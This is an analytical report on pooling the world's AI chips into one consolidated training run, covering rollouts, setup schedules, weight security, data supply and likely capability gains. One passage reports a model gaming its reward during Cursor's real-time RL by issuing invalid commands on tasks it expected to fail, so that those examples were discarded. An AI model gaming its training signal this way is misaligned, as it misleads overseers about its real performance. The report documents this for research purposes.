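INTELLECT-2 improved slightly on its starting model, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning, but its score for following instructions fell by about two points. INTELLECT-3 improved more, but it was trained on one cluster with a fast network, so it provides little evidence about how well training works across distant sites.

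Composer 2 is the best evidence for a consolidated fleet. Its rollout clusters had no direct connection to the training cluster and downloaded parameter changes from ordinary cloud storage. Training continued through several partial or complete outages of the rollout and task services. However, some of the improvement came from additional pretraining on code, and the score in the table is from Cursor's own test. On two public tests, Composer 2 beat its starting model by 9 and 14 points.

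As far as their reports say, all three runs used chips from one maker. A mixed fleet would have more trouble with small numerical differences. Senghaas and colleagues found that training and inference software can assign quite different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, which can crash a run after several days. They excluded tokens whose two probabilities differed too much. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's last layer at higher precision, the estimated ceiling on the model's success rate rose from 52% to 61%. *AuroraRL* (2026) is designed for rollouts on H100s, A100s and L40s in different clouds, but all of these are Nvidia chips.

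### Synthetic data and parallel experiments

Scattered chips can also generate text for pretraining, such as worked solutions or rewritten documents. The generating model can stay fixed, so each site can download it once and then only send data back. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt project to go to synthetic data and rollouts, though it warns that a new advance could favor centralized training again.

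The number of chips needed depends mostly on the generating model, because generation takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. At 10% utilization, a model with 32 billion active parameters could write 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days on about 150,000 H100e. A model with 4 trillion active parameters would need 18.5 million H100e, more than the whole reference fleet. A small generator needs far fewer chips, but its text might not be good enough to improve a much larger model.

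Inference fleets could also run research experiments. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 chip-hours, but most of their individual tests took no more than 16,000, which a 64-chip cluster could finish in about ten days. A firm that moved its main cluster to the large run could therefore continue its experiments elsewhere. A million chips could complete 150,000 such tests in 100 days, far more than researchers could plan and interpret.

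Whether this work counts as part of one run depends on how it affects the model's parameters. Rollouts count, because each update depends on them and they depend on earlier updates. Synthetic data can reasonably be counted if the organizer generates it for this model and trains on it. But Denain and Wu left synthetic data out of their figures for final runs, so including it would make a consolidated run look larger than past runs measured their way. Experiments may help engineers choose better settings, but they don't count because they change the parameters of other models.

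### The case for scattered compute

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, is among those who argue that the world's existing compute could improve a single model in this way. Pretraining may run short of text before it runs short of chips, while reinforcement learning generates its own data and doesn't need the chips to be close together. In one version of the argument, millions of working copies of the model send their new or difficult cases to a few thousand central chips, which return small parameter changes. Nesov cautions that nobody has shown reinforcement learning to be useful, or even to work, on that scale.

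The communication part of the argument is sound, given Composer 2. It is much less certain that so many rollouts would improve the model enough to justify the chips.

### Returns to more compute

Khatri and colleagues fitted the success rate on held-out problems, R, to the formula

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)**

where R₀ is the rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, Cmid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times Cmid achieves 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times achieves 99%. The second tenfold increase therefore adds only 8% of the total.

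The curve, fitted to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run, predicted the run's final results. The run used GB200s, so it took about 250,000 H100e-hours, which the reference fleet could supply in under a minute. The experiments are far too small to show where a consolidated run would level off, but they give good reason to expect that it would level off if the model and tasks stayed the same.

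A larger model can raise the performance ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This suggests that an organizer shouldn't devote all the available compute to rollouts for a small model just because it fits on scattered servers.

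Cursor found that its model's average result and its best result from several attempts both improved throughout reinforcement learning, so the model was solving some problems it had previously failed on every attempt. This contradicts some researchers' view that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. INTELLECT-3's scores were also still rising when its run ended.

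### The supply of tasks

INTELLECT-2 had 285,000 math and coding tasks. At INTELLECT-3's speed per chip, 16 million H100e would attempt each task 16 times in less than a minute. With a model of 4 trillion active parameters, the same attempts would take under five hours. A 100-day run would need vastly more tasks, or would have to repeat these hundreds of times or more.

Repeating problems works to some extent, since Khatri and colleagues made several passes through about 52,000 of them. But most of the value would probably have to come from new, harder and longer tasks, which are expensive to build and score. Cursor gave each programming task its own virtual machine and needed systems that could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines per cluster, so an organizer would need many ordinary processors as well as AI chips.

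Live users are another source of tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes how Cursor turns billions of tokens of customer interactions into rewards and releases a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In one comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. With this method, chips could contribute to training while still serving customers.

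The rewards are noisy, however, and the model can exploit them. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Ordinary requests may also be too easy to teach a frontier model much.

### How many rollouts one cluster can use

If 16 million H100e each did as much work per step as INTELLECT-3's chips, each update would use 137 million rollouts instead of 4,096. McCandlish and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to benefit from larger batches than other training does. But Khatri and colleagues report stable results for batches only 2.5 times their usual size, so the value of a 33,000-fold increase is unknown.

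Longer tasks would occupy more chips per rollout but limit the number of updates. If a rollout takes eight hours and can be at most eight updates old when it finishes, the cluster can make only one update an hour, or 2,400 in 100 days. Replacing the parameters partway through a rollout makes its later tokens more current, but its early tokens still come from an old version of the model.

The ratio of rollout compute to update compute gives a rough limit on the size of the fleet. At the ratios in the INTELLECT runs, a training cluster the size of Colossus 2 could use rollouts from about 4 to 7 million H100e. Harder tasks would raise that number. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success, so each update needs almost seven times as many rollouts as when every group is useful. A single large site could then use rollouts from 28 million H100e, though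 nearly all of those rollouts would be failed attempts.

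## How long it takes to start the run

Rollout sites can join months into a run, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The start date depends on the sites that train the model from the first step. Even if their networks and software are suitable, the organizer has to move existing users off the machines, set up and test the hardware, and check whether the training program works at the new scale.

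| Task | What it involves | What can go on at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear tenants | Moving or stopping their jobs and saving their stored data | Any work at sites that are already empty |
| Erase and reinstall | New operating systems, training software, network rules and permissions | Clearing other sites |
| Test the chips | Running every machine hard to expose faults | Reinstalling other machines |
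| Secure the sites | Controlling who can reach the machines, storage and links | All other tasks, if trials use a model not worth stealing |
| Place the data | Copying training text to each site | All other tasks except the full run |
| Run small trials | Training small models on a few thousand chips | All the tasks above, once one site is free |
| Scale up | Adding chips and sites in stages | Finishing work at sites that will join later |

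Sending the training data to the sites is quick. At 4 bytes per token, the 2,000-trillion-token run in earlier examples needs 8 petabytes of text. Each of 24 sites would need about 330 terabytes, which takes three days to download over a 10 Gb/s connection. The starting parameters are random numbers, so every site can generate the same ones instead of downloading them.

Software can do much of the setup on many machines at once. CoreWeave's IPO prospectus (2025) describes programs that install, test and monitor its machines automatically. CoreWeave also lets customers run training and inference on the same cluster, so a customer switching the chips it rents to training might not have to reinstall anything.

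In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Michael Intrator said the company could transfer its clusters from one client to another and use them for either training or inference. He had a reason to stress this because an analyst had asked about overcapacity. The claim is still plausible for CoreWeave, which says it builds to the most demanding specifications, but it doesn't apply to inference sites with weaker networks.

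### What a new cluster needs that an old one doesn't

CoreWeave's installation time fell from about three months to weeks during 2025, and its prospectus gives a best case of two weeks after the servers arrive, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*. These times include putting servers in place and connecting them. Chips that are already installed don't need those steps, so setup and testing alone should take less than two weeks at a site as well run as CoreWeave's best.

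xAI and Nvidia built the first phase of Colossus, with 100,000 Hopper chips, in 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to NVIDIA (2024). Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, also give 122 days. Berg and Ho say that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project.

The start and end dates of the 122 days are unclear. Fortune (2024) reported in early September that xAI had set up Colossus after choosing the site only in June, at most 95 days earlier. The count must therefore include work before xAI chose the site or after the cluster first ran. It also leaves out much of the wait for chips, because xAI took some from Tesla's supply. NVIDIA doesn't say how many chips were training on day 19, so we can't conclude that the building took the other 103 days.

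A consolidated run skips chip orders, construction, power connections and delivery. CoreWeave's main bottleneck in late 2025 was the powered shell, which Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race* defines as a building with its power and exterior complete but its interior unfinished. At the end of September 2025, CoreWeave had $6.9 billion of infrastructure not yet in service, $2.8 billion more than three months earlier. The company blamed the increase on a developer that was late with its buildings.

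### Why a large run needs trial runs

Some faults are too rare to find on a small cluster. A fault that affects each chip once in 100 years would appear about every five weeks on 1,000 chips, but every 53 minutes on a million. Engineers also choose settings such as the learning rate by extrapolating from tests on small models, and a larger trial can show that the extrapolation is wrong before the mistake wastes months of computing.

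OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025, is the best public description of this work. The company wanted about ten times the compute of GPT-4. No single cluster had enough, so it had to train across several, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian (quoted in the notes in *GPT-4.5*). To do this, it had to change how the software stored and updated the state of the run.

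OpenAI staff worked on GPT-4.5 for about a year before training began, according to quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. Researchers and systems engineers started designing the model together six to nine months before the run. They also did several "very large de-risking runs". OpenAI knew that a big new cluster was coming and may have done some of this preparation while waiting for it, so a year is not necessarily the minimum.

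Even after all this, OpenAI started the run with unresolved problems. Failures were frequent at first, partly because the hardware was new, but later became much rarer. The estimated time to completion on the team's status tracker was two years at one point, and it fell as engineers fixed problems during the run.

Some crashes happened only once every hundred or thousand steps, which made them easy to dismiss. Engineers eventually traced several seemingly unrelated problems to one bug in how PyTorch added up numbers. This explanation had received the fewest votes when the team voted on possible causes. The bug was in code that few users run, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the bug produced wrong results without warning.

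The run took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort". Weights & Biases adds that OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people using the improved system, so repeating a run at a known scale is much easier than reaching a new scale. An organizer with chips but no such team would have to recruit one, and most people with this experience work for a few competing developers.

A million H100e running for 100 days would provide about five times the training compute of Grok 4, a smaller jump than OpenAI attempted with GPT-4.5. The reference case would provide 83 times Grok 4's compute. Berg and Ho say scaling experiments and de-risking runs could delay a national project, but don't estimate how long they would take.

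### Protecting the parameters

Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run the model without paying for its training. In a DiLoCo run, and in most synchronous runs across sites, each site holds a complete copy of the parameters. A thief could therefore steal the model from a run on 24 campuses by breaching any one of them.

The model's size would do little to prevent its theft from a training site. Copying Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would take 32 hours over an ordinary business connection, but only six seconds over a 200 Tbps link between campuses. The organizer would have to encrypt the links between sites and tightly limit every other connection out of the building.

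Limiting outgoing traffic works better at rollout sites, which mainly send back text. If a site can send only 11 Mb/s, sending out a 500 GB model would take over four days even using the whole connection. A thief who had to hide the copy in 1% of the traffic would need more than a year. But 500 GB fits on one portable drive, so the site also needs guards and controls on who can touch the machines.

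Even after an organizer erases the disks at a former commercial site, malicious software can survive in firmware, the low-level code stored on a machine's components. CoreWeave also runs its own control software on separate processors inside its servers, outside the customer's operating system. The organizer would have to trust this software or replace it, and replacing it would take time and could make the machines harder to manage.

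Shared buildings are also a security problem. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had more than 250,000 chips in 32 data centers, an average of about 8,000 each. It counts leased parts of buildings as data centers, so a landlord's staff or another tenant may be able to get close to the machines. Recent Nvidia chips have a mode that protects the model's parameters from the site owner's software, but it doesn't stop every attack by someone with physical access.

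Because of these risks, the organizer would prefer large campuses with one tenant, in countries whose governments it trusts. Training already works best on large campuses, so strict security requirements might not rule out many of the best training sites. They would rule out more rollout sites, since many of those are small and scattered. The organizer could still use insecure sites to generate synthetic data with an openly released model, since its weights are already public.

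Security work can continue after training starts, because the parameters are nearly worthless at first and gain value as the model learns. But the organizer should check the firmware before the run, since an intruder who got in early could wait and copy the finished model.

### A firm using its own chips

The first schedule is for a firm that moves a million of its own H100e to one run. It assumes a few secure sites with training networks, chips from one maker, a finished model design, and a team that has recently trained a model nearly as large.

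| Task | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stop research jobs and move customers | 0–14 | Estimated |
| Reinstall and test machines | 3–24 | Estimated; Colossus took 19 days from first rack to training (measured) |
| Place the data | 0–7 | Estimated |
| Run small trials | 0–30 | Estimated |
| Scale up from 8,192 H100e to about a million | 30–60 | Estimated |
| First step on the full fleet | About 60 | Estimated |

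Scaling up takes seven doublings, so the schedule allows about four days for each. At 20 seconds per step, four days is about 17,000 steps. A fault that occurs once in a thousand steps would appear about 17 times, which might not be enough to find its cause.

The firm could take its first useful step around day 30 and add chips as the run continued. The critical batch size is small at the start of training, so a run can't use a very large fleet efficiently that early. Starting this way saves time, but a fault that appears only at full scale could damage the real model instead of a trial one.

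Without a finished design, the firm might need another six to nine months, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. It could do some of that work before moving any chips.

### A government combining several owners' sites

The second schedule is for a government that gathers most of the American fleet at 24 large campuses. It leaves out delays from litigation, network retrofits and new fiber routes.

| Task | Weeks | Basis |
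|---|---|---|
| Inspect sites and place orders | 0–6 | Estimated |
| Clear tenants, site by site | 4–13 | Estimated; Anthropic's takeover of Colossus 1 had a planned handover of about two months (contract terms) |
| Reinstall and test machines | 6–18 | Estimated; new CoreWeave hardware took two weeks to three months (reported by the company) |
| Secure the sites | 4–26 | Estimated, with no published comparison |
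| Place the data | 10–18 | Estimated |
| Recruit a team, adapt the software and run small trials | 0–22 | Estimated; joint design for GPT-4.5 took six to nine months (reported by OpenAI) |
| Join the sites in stages | 22–30 | Estimated |
| First step on the full fleet | About 30 | Estimated |

Joining the sites takes five stages (2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 sites) of about 11 days each. These stages are longer than the firm's because each one adds another owner's equipment and because problems between distant sites are harder to trace.

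The total of about seven months could be closer to five if a leading developer contributed a working program and its team. It could also exceed a year, since 22 weeks of preparation is less than OpenAI needed for a much smaller jump. The security estimate is the least certain, because the government might accept good commercial security or might require the standards it uses for classified work. Approving a building for classified work can take many months.

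The government could save money by clearing tenants later. At $2.74 per H100e-hour, keeping the 11.2 million H100e in the United States idle costs about $5 billion a week. If the government emptied only a few sites for the trials, most tenants could stay until a few weeks before their site was due to join the run. Engineers would then have less time to find faulty machines.

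## How large the run could be, and what it would gain

With no losses, the 16 million H100e in the reference case would perform 4.1e28 FLOP in 100 days, or 83 times Grok 4's training compute. No organizer would get that much, because some chips can't be obtained, others have no training network or differ too much from the rest, and all of them sometimes stop or wait for data.

The table applies these discounts to four actors. Most of the percentages are judgments from thin evidence, so the results are rough.

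| Actor | H100e within reach | With a training network | Compatible | Uptime | Utilization | Training compute | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | 0.87–2.0 million | 80–90% | 80–90% | 80–95% | 25–40% | 1.0e27–5.3e27 FLOP | 2–11 |
| A firm renting widely | 1.4–4.0 million | 75–85% | 80–85% | 80–90% | 25–40% | 1.5e27–9.0e27 FLOP | 3–18 |
| United States government | 4.5–10 million | 40–75% | 60–85% | 75–90% | 25–35% | 1.7e27–1.7e28 FLOP | 3.5–35 |
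| Coalition of states | 5.0–12.5 million | 40–75% | 60–85% | 75–90% | 25–35% | 1.9e27–2.2e28 FLOP | 4–43 |

In the high case, the US government reaches 10 million of the 16 million H100e, which cuts the reference figure from 4.1e28 to 2.6e28 FLOP. Network limits reduce it to 1.9e28, compatibility problems to 1.7e28 and downtime to 1.5e28. Utilization of 35% instead of 30% then raises it to 1.7e28. In the low case, the figure is 1.2e28 after accounting for the share of compute reached, 4.7e27 after networks, 2.8e27 after compatibility, 2.1e27 after uptime and 1.7e27 after utilization.

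The low figure for the large firm's reach is the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research, and the high figure is the half of Google's operating chips that doesn't go to its cloud. Renting adds 0.5 to 2 million H100e. Under the earlier assumptions about how readily users give up chips, renting 2 million would raise the price by 31% to 95%. The low figure for the government is based on courts, contracts and exemptions putting 60% of the chips in the United States off limits, and the high figure is based on about 10% being off limits. Allies add 0.5 to 2.5 million H100e.

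The network share is the least certain estimate, because nobody has counted the chips that have a training network. Its low value of 40% is close to the share of world compute at the 86 large sites Epoch AI tracked in September 2026. For compatibility, the low value of 60% is a little below the share of Hoppers and Blackwells in the stock. The 85% value assumes that many TPUs and Trainium chips can train in groups of their own.

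Each low result is the product of five pessimistic values and each high result the product of five optimistic ones, so the true value is probably well inside the range. The geometric mean of the government's range is about 5.5e27 FLOP, or 11 times Grok 4's training compute. Multiplying the discounts together may also lower the estimates too much, because the newest chips are more likely to be at sites with good networks.

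Only the government and the coalition could pass 1e28 FLOP, the level at which data movement begins to reduce utilization in a three-month run. If utilization then falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, the government's high case drops from 1.7e28 to about 1.4e28 or 1.5e28. This loss is much smaller than those from reach and networks. The faster growth in batch size that Epoch AI also considered would eliminate it at this scale.

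Synchronizing rarely could cause a larger loss of efficiency. If 24 campuses trained as separate DiLoCo groups, the estimated penalty would make 1.7e28 FLOP about as useful as 0.9e28 FLOP of ordinary training.

With the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026, all these results would nearly double. The government's low case would be 3.4e27 FLOP, slightly less than the 3.9e27 that Colossus 2 could perform alone at 30% utilization. A government that expected so many obstacles would do better to take over only the largest site.

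### Converting compute into years

One way to value a larger run is to ask how long developers would take to reach the same size anyway. If training compute grows by a constant factor each year,

**years saved = log(multiple of the baseline) ÷ log(annual growth factor)**

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, and 4x to 5x is a reasonable range. How much the run would gain depends heavily on the baseline. The table compares each run with Grok 4 and with the 4.5e27 FLOP that OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could perform in 100 days at 30% utilization.

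| Run | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years saved | Multiple of OpenAI's fleet | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 million H100e, no discounts | 83 | 2.7–3.2 | 9.2 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Coalition, high case | 43 | 2.3–2.7 | 4.8 | 1.0–1.1 |
| US government, high case | 35 | 2.2–2.6 | 3.8 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Firm renting widely, high case | 18 | 1.8–2.1 | 2.0 | 0.4–0.5 |
| US government, low case | 3.5 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.4 | None |

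Grok 4 is too low a baseline, because it is only the largest run with a public estimate. No estimates exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, and Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. OpenAI's whole fleet is too high a baseline for the end of 2025, because OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

A third baseline comes from extending the trend. If the largest run has grown 4 to 5 times a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached 3e27 to 4e27 FLOP by November 2026. An organizer at that date would have had about 31 million H100e to gather, enough for 8.0e28 FLOP before discounts. That would put the consolidated run 1.8 to 2.3 years ahead of the trend. The discounts in the government's high case reduce this gain by 0.5 to 0.6 years, leaving somewhat more than a year.

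### Berg and Ho's national project

Berg and Ho made the best-known estimate of what a US national project could achieve. In July 2025, they concluded that it could complete a 2e29 FLOP run by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of schedule.

They calculated the project's compute in two ways. The first starts from the Apollo program, which at its peak took about 0.8% of US GDP, a share equal to $244 billion a year today. They assumed three years of such spending, with 20% going to costs other than hardware and chip speed per dollar rising 30% a year. A 100-day run using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization would then reach 1.2e29 FLOP.

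The second calculation extrapolates Nvidia's revenue and the US share of AI compute to get 27 million H100e, which Berg and Ho converted to around 3e29 FLOP. At the precision and utilization they used in the first calculation, that capacity would give 1.9e29 FLOP, which is closer to their headline estimate. With 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization, it would give 7.0e28 FLOP, or 140 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

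The United States had about 11.2 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, so the project would need another 16 million from purchases in 2026 and 2027 to reach 27 million. The 27 million figure follows the existing sales trend, so the project would mostly be taking over purchases that American companies would have made anyway.

Berg and Ho separately estimate that pooling alone would provide 4 to 5 times the compute of the largest project, a gain of about a year. They assume that the ratio of a project's computing resources to its largest run stays constant and that the government can't speed up the supply of energy. Newer data supports their estimate as a rough figure. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, and the whole United States had 6.4 times as much. Merging the five developers' compute would therefore save a little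 under a year, and merging all the compute in the country would save a little over a year, before any discounts.

Berg and Ho projected too few chips. If the United States kept 70% of the stock and quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, American owners would have had 27 million H100e by about the end of September 2026, more than a year earlier than projected. Chips also improved faster than Berg and Ho assumed, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) was closer for the world as a whole. It projected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, when about 20 million had been sold, and 40 million at the end of 2026, when the total would be about 48 million at the same growth rate.

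Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about four times the Apollo-sized budget. A government that added spending on the scale of that budget would mostly be bidding against companies for the same chips, unless manufacturers could raise production to match.

Berg and Ho's estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. It rests in part on multiplying the machines' rated power by 40% utilization, but a chip doing 40% of its peak arithmetic usually draws much more than 40% of its rated power, because it also uses energy to move data. Without that factor, the estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a demand of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e, which scales to roughly 18 gigawatts for 27 million. The higher number would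 be a serious problem for one giant site, since Berg and Ho were counting on 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027, but it matters much less for chips that stay where they are.

### Pooling works only once

Training runs have been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, partly because the leading developers have taken a larger share of it each year. A consolidated run would take all the available chips at once, so the organizer's next run could grow only as fast as the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025, and it grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

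Consolidation is more valuable now than it would be under the assumptions in Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030, because developers have a smaller share of the world's compute. The study assumed that one company might have a third of AI data center capacity and put 80% of it into a single run, or 26% of the total. OpenAI had only about 11% of operating chips at the end of 2025, so putting 80% of them into one run would have used 9% of the world's stock.

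The advantage of pooling shrinks as the largest developers' share of the stock grows. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the stock triples. They double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five. At the same growth rates, if an organizer kept the whole stock pooled as it grew, its lead over a single developer would halve in about 2.4 years. Dean expected the two or three largest users to have 15% to 20% each by the end of 2027.

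If the organizer returned the chips after 100 days, the lead would end sooner. The organizer would have one model ahead of its time but could not train a larger successor until its ordinary fleet caught up.

Preparation also reduces the gain. In the previous section's schedules, a firm starts its full fleet after about 60 days and a government after about 30 weeks, five months later. In the government's high case, that delay would cut the lead over OpenAI's fleet from 0.8–1.0 years to 0.4–0.6. The world's stock of compute would also grow by almost half in those five months.

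### Whether there is enough text

A larger run needs more training text. At 20 tokens per parameter and 6 FLOP per parameter and token,

**training compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²**

The reference case's 4.1e28 FLOP would therefore train a dense model with about 18 trillion parameters on 370 trillion tokens. The compute in the government's high case would train one with 12 trillion parameters on 240 trillion tokens.

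*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times. The paper calculates that this stock would support a run of 5e28 FLOP, though the simpler formula above gives 2.7e28. At the low end of the interval, the text would run out at about 3e27 FLOP, so even one large firm might need more text.

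The organizer could keep the text fixed and train a larger model. Using a simple model of this strategy, Villalobos and colleagues found that it can provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains level off. The organizer could also add images, video or synthetic data. Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, including other media and repeated use. The range is wide because the value of nontext data is so uncertain.

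Too much repetition makes a model memorize its training text and predict new text worse. One formula that captures this, developed by Lovelace and colleagues, is

**loss = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ**

for N parameters, U unique tokens and R passes through them. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The last term is the penalty for repetition. It is zero for a single pass, and it grows with the number of passes and the size of the model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also found that larger models lose more from a shortage of unique text. This is bad news for an organizer that wants to use extra chips to train a much larger model.

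*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding compute while the amount of training text stays fixed. With 100 million tokens, an earlier training recipe reached its best loss, 3.35, at 1e19 FLOP and was predicted to do worse with more compute. Better settings lowered the loss to 3.27 at the same compute. With ten times as much compute, training several models and averaging their predictions lowered the loss to below 3.20.

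This averaging, called ensembling, would suit a scattered fleet because each campus could train its own model on the same text and exchange nothing with the others until the end. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that combining ensembles with larger models and much stronger regularization, which discourages memorization, helped about as much as a fivefold increase in text. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they trained a single model, one-eighth the total size of an eight-model ensemble, to imitate it, and this model kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

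These experiments used a few hundred million tokens, about a million times less than the estimated stock of text. Kim and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that the savings will persist with more data, but nobody has tested this near frontier scale. Xu and colleagues got a smaller gain, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, by hiding random words in the input. An organizer would probably have enough text for a run of 1e28 FLOP, but a run several times larger would depend on much less proven methods.

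### Running costs and lost research

A model that makes the best use of training compute can be too expensive to run. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, 10% utilization and $2.74 per H100e-hour, the dense 12-trillion-parameter model from the government's high case would cost about $180 per million tokens. The government might pay that for a few important problems, but most customers would not pay it for ordinary work.

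With the same training compute, the organizer could make the model a fifth the size and train it on five times as much text. Running it would cost about $37 per million tokens, but training it would take 1,200 trillion tokens, four times the central estimate of the stock of public text. A mixture-of-experts model would ease the problem. The organizer could also train a smaller model to imitate the large one, with some loss of quality.

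The run would also displace research. Final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and Dean projected that in 2027 a leading developer would put about 35% of its compute into experiments and 20% into training runs. If those proportions are close to optimal, moving nearly all the chips to one run would produce a larger model trained with worse methods.

If a firm stopped every experiment for 100 days, it could lose up to 0.3 years of progress in training methods. In its high case, a firm renting widely gains only 0.4 to 0.5 years over OpenAI's fleet, so the loss could cancel more than half of that. Moving experiments to chips the run couldn't use would reduce the loss.

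### The size of the capability gain

The case for a large gain rests on past increases in training compute. GPT-4 used about four orders of magnitude more than GPT-2, which barely wrote coherent text. The reference case exceeds Grok 4 by 1.9 orders of magnitude, nearly half that increase, and the government's high case exceeds it by 1.5. Epoch AI attributes a significant portion of recent improvements to compute, so a jump this large could produce a model that is clearly better at many tasks.

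However, the government's high case is only about four times OpenAI's fleet (0.6 orders of magnitude). GPT-4 also improved on GPT-2 through better methods and much more text, and extra chips provide neither.

Scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much prediction error would fall. In the Chinchilla law, the part of the error that comes from a model's limited size is inversely proportional to the 0.34 power of its parameter count, and the best parameter count grows with the square root of compute. With enough fresh text, 83 times as much compute would cut that part of the error by 53%. The government's high case would cut it by 45% compared with a model trained with Grok 4's compute, but by only 20% compared with one that OpenAI's fleet could train. These percentages don't show which new tasks the model could perform.

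Benchmark results give another estimate of the gain. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. At those rates, the 0.8 to 1.0 years that the government saves over OpenAI's fleet would add 5 to 14 points. Both rates include the effects of better algorithms and data as well as more compute, so even 5 points could be too high. A gain of 14 points would also require reinforcement learning to keep improving models with far more compute, and in published results the improvement levels off when the model and tasks stay the same.

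This evidence suggests a modest gain for a single firm, even one that rents widely, because one of the largest developers could come close to matching such a run with its own chips. For the US government, a gain of about a year of progress is plausible if most of the chips are usable. A three-year gain would require nearly the whole stock, almost no losses, and competitors that had made no progress since Grok 4.

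A lead of less than a year could still matter a great deal to a government in a race. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay that predicts a government-led merger of the leading labs, argues that even a lead of months could decide a military conflict. It urges the United States and its allies to "use every GPU we can find", but doesn't estimate how much compute that would provide. The argument holds only if the model is powerful enough for a few months to matter, and a larger run doesn't guarantee that.
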